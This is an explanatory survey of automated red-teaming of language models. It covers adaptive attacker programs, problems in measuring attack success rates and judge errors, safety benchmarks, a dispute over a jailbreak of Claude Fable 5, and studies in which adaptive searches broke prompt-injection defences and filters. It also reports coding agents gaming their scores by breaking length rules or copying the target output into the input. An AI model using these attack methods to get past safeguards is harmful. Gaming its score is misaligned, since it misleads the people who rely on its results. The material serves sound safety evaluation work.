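*CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards variety in both the broad strategy and the detailed content of attacks, and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method. However, the list of strategies is fixed in advance, so the reward can't account for strategies outside it.

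Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, controlled the attacker model's instructions without changing its weights. They used about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics that other researchers had gathered from the internet. Instead of picking combinations at random, as earlier work had done, they trained a tiny neural network, with about 2,200 weights in its simplest form, to choose from 500 random combinations at each attempt. The attacker model then turned the chosen request and tactic into an attack.

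The network learns from each result which combinations are likely to work. It also estimates its own uncertainty, and sometimes tries an unfamiliar combination that might work. Once a combination succeeds, the program does not use it again. Variety comes from this exploration and the ban on repeats, as there is no explicit reward for it.

The researchers tested a cautious setting that explored more and an aggressive one that relied more on what already worked. The table shows their results for 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B. Higher similarity means less variety.

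| How the program chose combinations | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Cautious setting | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Aggressive setting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The cautious setting produced more successful attacks than random choice, across more requests and with about the same variety. The aggressive setting found nearly three times as many successful attacks as the cautious one, but on fewer requests. A developer might prefer the aggressive setting for collecting training examples of a known weakness, but probably not for finding unknown weaknesses.

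### Learning during the attack

A narrow attacker is less of a problem if the aim is to get one particular request through. *Red-TTT* trains an attacker model on that request alone. It splits its attempts into rounds and updates a small set of added weights after each round. It discards those weights before moving on to another request or target, so the attacker model always starts from the same point. With 120 attempts per request, this method raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%.

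The baseline was the same attacker model making the same number of attempts without updates. The researchers used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and three kinds of attacker. Updating the attacker raised the average success rate from 42.8% to 63.2% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 47.2% to 63.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of the attackers had already been trained to jailbreak models through reinforcement learning, and it improved too.

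In one test on Llama-3-8B, the attacker model succeeded on 49% of requests without updates, 50% with standard GRPO and 66% with *Red-TTT*'s version. Standard GRPO reinforces every attack that scores above average. Because someone trying to break a model needs only one attack to work, *Red-TTT* mainly reinforces the best attempts, and this emphasis grows in later rounds. It also keeps the best earlier attacks and trains on them again. Without this replay, success fell to 46%.

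In that test, the attacker model without updates would have needed roughly 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT. This figure may not apply to other models. The reward also included the score from a classifier that helped decide whether attacks succeeded, so the attacker model could have learned to fool the classifier. Red-TTT kept its lead when the researchers checked some of the results with a separate judge.

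### Agents that rewrite the attack program

In all these methods, people wrote the program that runs the attack. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave that job to Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent. The agent can edit only one file, which contains the code that generates attacks. A separate program, which the agent may not change, runs the code for five minutes and has three models from different companies judge the answers. An attack counts as successful if at least two of the three judge it successful.

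Attack success makes up 60% of the overall score. The rest depends on how varied and new the attacks are, and how many kinds of harm and targets they cover. The agent reads the results, writes down a theory of why some attacks failed, and edits the code to test it. It keeps the change if the score goes up and undoes it otherwise.

To test whether rewriting code helped, the researchers ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. The version that could change only numerical settings averaged 46% success in the later cycles. The one that could also write new attack templates reached 64%, and the one with full control of the code reached 79%. Full control allowed the agent, for example, to choose different attacks for different kinds of harm.

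The researchers then collected 200 successful prompts and tried them on five models that the agent hadn't practised on. The prompts worked 40% of the time on average, ranging from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model the agent had practised on, to 3% on GPT-5.2. The average was 17 percentage points higher than that of the strongest of eight existing collections, but some of those had been public for years, so developers may have trained against them. In a second run, the agent practised on GPT-5.4 and produced a set of prompts that worked on that model 12.2% of the time. The two runs together cost $116.

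*Claudini* uses a similar loop to improve gradient search. The agent writes the search algorithm, which then finds the suffixes. The agent starts with the code and results of 33 published methods. It proposes a new version, runs it with a fixed amount of computing power and uses the result to plan the next.

Besides the attacks on OpenAI's safeguard classifier described earlier, the researchers had the agent develop algorithms on the artificial task of forcing three small open models to output random tokens. They then used the best algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The algorithm made the model output a chosen word in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agent had not used that model or any prompt injection task while developing the algorithm. However, the attack needs white-box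 access.

An agent working towards a score may find ways to raise it without doing the job. After running out of real improvements, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. This improved the score in practice runs but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could copy the required output into the input, which solved the artificial task without improving the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem in a trained attacker model, which sometimes wrote the harmful answer itself instead of getting the target to write it.

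### Do these systems invent or recombine?

*Claudini* tested how much its agents depended on earlier work by giving them only GCG, the original gradient method, instead of the full library of 33 methods. Performance was measured by the loss on the artificial task, where lower is better and zero means the target model is certain to produce the required tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with GCG alone, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03. With GCG alone, both agents did worse than the best published method after ordinary automatic tuning. Even in this test they could still find earlier work on the internet, and Claude found another published method there.

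The successful algorithms mostly combined two or more existing methods and adjusted their settings. *Claudini* found few new ideas, mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again, one of which was already standard in other kinds of optimisation. But tuning alone can't explain the results, because the researchers also gave a conventional tuning program 100 trials on each of 25 published methods, and Claude beat the program's best result with its sixth experiment.

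Gautam and colleagues make a stronger claim for AutoRISE, describing its agent as inventing new techniques. Several of these explicitly combined attacks that the researchers had supplied. Against the hardest targets, the agent relied on two others: hiding requests in a cipher, and filling the conversation with examples before the harmful request. Its instructions had suggested encoding requests, and the second technique is a form of many-shot jailbreaking, which researchers already knew about in 2024. The agent still had to work out which technique suited which target and write code that made it effective. This raised its success rate above the 1–2% it had achieved with the supplied techniques.

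A new combination of old methods can break a defence that resisted each of them separately, so the distinction between recombining methods and inventing them may matter less to a defender than it seems. It matters more for predicting what such agents will do next. *Claudini* suggests that its set-up may have limited the agents, because they had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would stop halfway to see what was going wrong.

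## What does an attack success rate tell us?

AutoRISE's saved prompts worked 40% of the time on models that its agent had not practised on, and Best-of-N worked on 89% of harmful requests to GPT-4o. These attack success rates don't show which attack is stronger, because the first is the share of single attempts that worked, while the second is the share of requests for which at least one of up to 10,000 attempts worked.

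### Attempts, goals and systems

Suppose a tester picks 50 forbidden goals for an assistant, such as writing a fake bank notice, and makes 100 attempts at each. If 50 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 1%. The success rate per goal is 100% if each goal has one success, but only 2% if all 50 successes come from one poorly guarded goal. A survey that counts whole systems would list the assistant as broken in both cases.

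The success rate per attempt is useful for estimating how often a casual user who tries once will succeed. The rate per goal is a better guide to how often someone who keeps trying will succeed. The share of systems broken measures only whether anyone has found a successful attack on each system, so it tends towards 100% as testing goes on. In a public competition, nearly all attempts can therefore fail even though every model is broken at least once.

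*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that an "attack" success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attempts that succeed, and that papers often don't explain how they calculated it. One of its examples is a comparison by Huang and colleagues between GCG and a newer method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks tokens. On Llama-2-13B, GCG scored 31% and the newer method 89%. But GCG got one answer per request, while the newer method got 392 (eight at each of 49 settings) and needed only the most promising one to succeed.

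### How repetition adds up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after k = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) attempts, which is roughly 0.69 / p when p is small.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Attempts for an even chance |
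|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | 139 |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 1,386 |

Even a 0.5% attack success rate can leave a system unsafe, because an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 independent attempts, and a patient person could make that many by hand. Small differences near zero also matter. A drop from 0.5% to 0.05% is less than half a percentage point, but it means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks systems by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker, which makes such differences easier to see.

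The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard and that attempts are independent, and neither is true in practice. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on 5% of goals and no chance on the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 0.5%, so the formula predicts that the attacker will achieve half the goals within 139 attempts at each. The attacker would actually achieve nearly all the easy goals and none of the others, for a success rate of about 5%. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, using the average p overestimates how many the attacker will achieve over repeated attempts, which probably explains why Best-of-N's success rate rose more slowly than the formula predicts.

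An attacker who learns has the opposite effect on the result. PAIR's attacker model reads each refusal before it writes the next prompt, so its later attempts should be more likely to succeed than its first. A technique that works on one goal may also work immediately on many others. Developers can reduce the attacker's chances again by closing accounts or blocking techniques they notice. A success rate per attempt from a short test may therefore understate the danger from a program that adapts, although it will tend to exaggerate the danger from one that repeats itself.

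Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that the success rate per goal can change while the rate per attempt stays the same. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 answers to each request at each of 49 settings. Some of the settings varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. The success rate per answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on each attempt, but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. Many of those then succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

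Plain repetition can rival a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on Llama-2-7B, giving each about 50 attempts per request. The best method scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and scored 83%, although they used a different judge.

Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category, as evidence that the models broke OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that clearly broke no rule. When a model answers a harmless request, the answer still counts as a successful attack.

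### When the judge is wrong

Even with well-chosen goals, a judge can miss real successes and flag harmless answers. If α is the true success rate, the average rate that a test reports is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On system A, the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On system B, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. B looks much less safe than A only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

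In real tests, judges can count failed attacks as successes. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Gibberish suffixes may cause a similar problem if they confuse the target model into making up answers, which commonly used judges tend to count as successes. Huang and colleagues had to filter out answers that contained only a special token because their judge had marked them as harmful.

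False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If a system's true attack success rate is 0.5%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, the measured rate would be about 1.4%, and about 70% of the reported successes would be false. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a program that makes 100 failed attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and a program that stops at the first flagged answer would record that as a break. For well-protected systems, somebody needs to read the flagged answers, as Hughes and colleagues did.

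An attack may also fool the judge along with the target. Rando and colleagues warn that a strong attack can then look like a failure, because the judge rates a harmful answer as harmless. They also warn that if a defence blocks every answer that a judge model rates as unsafe, and the tester uses the same judge, the defence will get a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses.

### Answers that comply but don't help

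Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. But a model can agree to explain how to make a weapon and then give vague or incorrect instructions. People without expert knowledge also find it hard to tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

Souly, Lu and colleagues designed StrongREJECT (2024) to deal with this. It has 313 forbidden questions that call for specific information, and a judge model that rates how specific and convincing each answer is. A refusal scores zero, and other answers score between zero and one. Earlier judges had rated many jailbreaks as much more effective than human raters did. Souly and colleagues also applied jailbreaks to a model that had no training to refuse, and its answers got worse, which suggests that jailbreaks can make a model less competent.

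In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this loss with questions that have checkable answers. They trained models to refuse mathematics problems, jailbroke them, and marked their answers. All the attacks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%, depending on the attack. Mathematics is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but it allows a much more reliable test than asking a judge whether instructions for a weapon sound right.

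The data company Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, scores the request and the response separately. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that graders rate the request before they see the response, because a dangerous response makes the request look more malicious. The graders then ask what the user would still have to do to cause harm, such as write the code after getting an explanation, or only choose a target after getting working code. The same working scanner is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim.

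Oathout and colleagues ran 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts on six models in September 2026. Their judge counted an answer as a violation only if it was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of prompts, while the best two closed models stayed below 1%. Because the prompts and the judging rule were the same for every model, this gap is more informative than most comparisons between papers. But each prompt was a single message, so the figures don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who sent follow-up messages.

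### What the standard benchmarks measure

Shared benchmarks are meant to remove some of these differences. HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether attacks can get a model to carry out any of 510 harmful behaviours, including some that involve images or copyrighted text. It supplies trained judge models and fixes the length of the answers, because length affects the measured success rate. The HarmBench paper compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

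JailbreakBench, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues released the same year, is smaller, with 100 harmful requests. It stores the exact prompts that worked so that other researchers can rerun them. It also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject, which helps to expose a defence that scores well by refusing everything.

AgentDojo, also from 2024, measures indirect prompt injection. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel agency, where an agent does ordinary tasks while an attacker's instructions sit in the emails or files it reads. The benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 security tests. Ordinary code checks what happened, for example whether money reached the attacker's account, so a persuasive answer can't affect the result. AgentDojo also records whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent could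 resist attacks by ignoring all its email but would then be useless to the user.

These tests become less informative with age. Once the goals and attacks are public, they can end up in training data, and developers can train against them directly. A model may then refuse familiar wordings, such as GPTFuzzer's old templates, but still comply when the wording is new. A low score against a fixed set of attacks therefore shows that those attacks fail, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who adapts to the defence. For this reason, AgentDojo lets researchers add new tasks and attacks.

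Another response is to keep benchmark questions private, as the security company Gray Swan does, so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In November 2026, that chance for help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But outsiders can't inspect private questions. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless requests among the supposedly harmful ones only because Chu and colleagues had published their questions.

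Developers can also choose which tests to report. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. To make results comparable, it reports how 24 models performed on the same five tests, including HarmBench. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with an adversarial test of its own. The index gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

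### What counted as a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models went offline because of a disagreement over how to count one bypass. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

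Amazon researchers then found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic shared their paper with Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

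On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg News, which saw Lutnick's letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, 2026), but the letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

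Anonymous officials gave a fuller explanation in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. A source close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that other agencies had not reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reported. In press comments quoted by CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner suspected another motive and pointed to the administration's hostility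 toward Anthropic.

Moussouris argued that the paper showed little because asking a model to fix code is a defensive request, and a model that couldn't do it would be worse at protecting software. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that opposed the controls and said other available models could do similar work. When Anthropic tested that claim, three other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5, and all eight that the company tried could write the same exploit.

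These results are good evidence that the Amazon technique did not give access to any special capabilities, although they come from the company with the most to lose. They don't cover whatever the other five companies found. But no public evidence supports the officials' claim about the model's full cyber abilities.

Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass at all, which is harder to accept. Fable 5 had refused to look for security flaws and then did a job that required finding them, and Kahn notes that an attacker could use the same process to spot weaknesses. By the usual definition, this was a jailbreak. Anthropic called it a minor one because it reached only into the classifiers' safety margin. Fable 5 would have failed a test that counted any bypass but passed one that counted only universal jailbreaks.

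The government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would only weaken the model for defenders. The classifier blocked most uses of the technique, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

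The dispute led to proposals for grading jailbreaks by severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the government assess how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could reproduce it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4 based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software flaws, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

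On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, however widely it works. The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, but one that does so now would score zero because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to estimate the harm from one jailbreak, but it makes the score depend on other companies' products. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the same failure in Fable 5 gets a lower score, even though Fable 5 is no better protected.

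## Do published defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Researchers who publish a defence usually report that it stopped almost every attack, but they often test it only against fixed attacks from a public collection.

Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. According to Nasr and colleagues, attackers regularly broke defences published at leading conferences with variations on simple, known attacks. Only training models on new attacks generated throughout the process gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

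With language models, researchers mostly went back to testing defences against fixed lists of prompts, or against a general attack such as GCG that they had not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025. They took 12 defences and chose the attacks they thought most likely to break each one. They ran their evolutionary search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, against the eight defences that protected agents from prompt injection in AgentDojo. They trained an attacker model with GRPO for the other four. This model had no safety training and was given a description of the defence. It made five attempts per session and received the target's answer and a score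 after each one. More than 500 people also attacked AgentDojo agents in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the 12 defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that an algorithm has tuned to block jailbreaks. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded over 95% of the time. The trained attacker model reached 98% against RPO. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching try to keep the model's attention on the user's task, so the search found injections that presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task. If Omar asks for a summary of his mail, repeating his request doesn't help once an email has led the assistant to treat forwarding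 the customer list as part of the job.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. The trained attacker model succeeded in every test against StruQ and on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a separate study that also reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, after three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation. The models had learned to resist the attacks they were trained on, but this didn't carry over to new ones. Many successful attacks imitated system prompts.

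Four of the defences are filters that flag suspicious text. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions, so a filter that caught them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

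The last two defences use a hidden check. Data Sentinel gives a separate model the incoming text, with instructions to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. The trained attacker model found text that passed this check and still switched the main model to another task, by redefining the terms of the original one. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time with one. With the description, it quickly found injections that took effect only during the real run.

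The table covers the seven AgentDojo defences that developers can add to an existing model. It leaves out the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini, which never worked, even without a defence.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
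| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini gives the strongest evidence for adaptive testing. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting's 1% is similarly misleading. It matches the result on Meta SecAlign, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack.

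Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences added no robustness. Their results for Gemini support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, so some of that drop may be due to chance. Some defences also slowed the attacker down. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini, it needed a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. But 46 queries is still very little work for a program, and PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

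### People against the search program

The competition and the search had 29 scenarios in common. A single run of the search succeeded in 69% of them. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but up to about 500 people were trying. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. One run of the search was therefore about as good as a strong individual, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would do considerably better.

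The competition also shows that a defence can help a lot and still fail. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%, but the remaining successes were enough to break the agent.

### Does the attacker learn, or just keep trying?

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke eight defences for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, seven months before Nasr and colleagues. They assumed white-box access to both the agent and its defence, and tested agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, in 100 cases. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. Without a defence, ordinary injections had succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent.

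To get past a filter, Zhan and colleagues extended GCG so that it worked on both models at once. It minimised

L = α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect

where L_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to use the attacker's chosen tool, L_detect falls as the filter becomes more likely to rate the text as safe, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. When the two models split text into different tokens, the program worked on the two goals in alternate steps. One filter had flagged 61% of ordinary injections against the Vicuna agent, but it flagged only 1% of those with an optimised string.

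Another defence paraphrases incoming text to destroy such strings. To attack it, Zhan and colleagues first found a string that controlled the agent, then a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first. Each attack usually worked best against the defence it was designed for.

These experiments don't separate the effect of learning from the effect of making many attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, tests this distinction directly. In its 21 scenarios, an attacker model has up to 15 rounds to make a target break a rule, such as by leaking a password or approving a paper because of forged reviews. The attacker model retains everything from earlier rounds, while the target starts each round afresh.

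After one round, the success rate was 0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and still rising. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker model that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, it failed in all 36, despite having 15 attempts at each. The attacker's successes in those scenarios therefore depended on learning from earlier attempts, although 36 contests is a small sample.

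Memory helps the target too. When it had access to the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%, or to 15% when the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. Real attackers can avoid this by opening a new session each time, unless the provider links the sessions.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple defence, a paragraph telling the target to trust its original task over later additions. Across six scenarios, this reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that depended on fake authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In the scenario about leaking a password, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests with or without the defence. A simple defence can remove one weakness and leave another unchanged, and an average over all scenarios would not show this.

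### The attackers' advantages

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers help that few criminals would have. The search received its usual detailed feedback, and filters also returned their confidence scores. The stranger who emails Omar's travel agency would probably see nothing. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, use a similarly generous set-up and warn that their results don't estimate real-world risk, partly because every failed attempt is a chance to get caught. A 95% success rate under these conditions therefore doesn't mean that 95% of malicious emails would work.

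The study also did not test every known kind of defence, so it does not show that they all fail. Most of the 12 it tested came from academic research, and the filters were mainly small classifiers, much weaker than the large safeguard classifiers that now protect some leading models. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. They note that such defences suit only some tasks.

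Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each defence alone and that a combination might be stronger. Nasr and colleagues report that combining filters didn't stop their attacks, but they give no separate figures for this. The closest results they give are for Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model that they paired with each of the seven added defences. The search's success rate ranged from 64% with PIGuard to 99% with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, so two layers were not enough to stop it, at least when both were weak.

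Results on small models may not apply to large ones either. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG and TAP to attack agents. Injections developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so Zhan and colleagues' white-box attacks probably wouldn't either. TAP still succeeded when it attacked GPT-5 directly, at least once in four attempts on 30% of the tasks.

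Adaptive attacks sometimes raise the success rate by less than Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

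### When an attack fails

A defence may survive a test only because the attack was poor. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used standard GRPO to train an attacker model against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of the model that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The attacker succeeded on an average of 5% of single attempts, and a tester who stopped there might have declared the defence sound. But the attacker had learned little because almost every attack failed during training, and it soon began to repeat itself.

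Yin and colleagues changed the attacker model's training to reward varied output whenever the model became too repetitive, and to give extra weight to its rare successes. Its success rate then rose to 87% for a single attempt and 100% within ten. The attacker had trained on only 100 examples of one kind of task, but its attacks worked on 12 other kinds. Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defences on Qwen3-4B, and none both resisted the attack and left the model useful for ordinary work.

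*RAISED* (2026) introduces a newer defence and tests it against the PISmith attack. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker model never earned any reward. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks. This caution is sensible, because standard GRPO had done badly against a defence that turned out to be weak.

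Even an adaptive search may miss a simple weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, which fakes the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique in every scenario, but it evidently didn't explore it thoroughly.

### Newer defences

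Several defences published since Nasr and colleagues' study have at least partly withstood adaptive tests. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, reports white-box tests with five attacks on five models. It cut PAIR's success rate on Llama-3 from 50% to zero, but TAP's rate on Mistral stayed at 58%. The strongest attack on Vicuna alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, and its success rate fell only from 94% to 88%. An attacker who can choose the method would therefore still succeed against most of these models.

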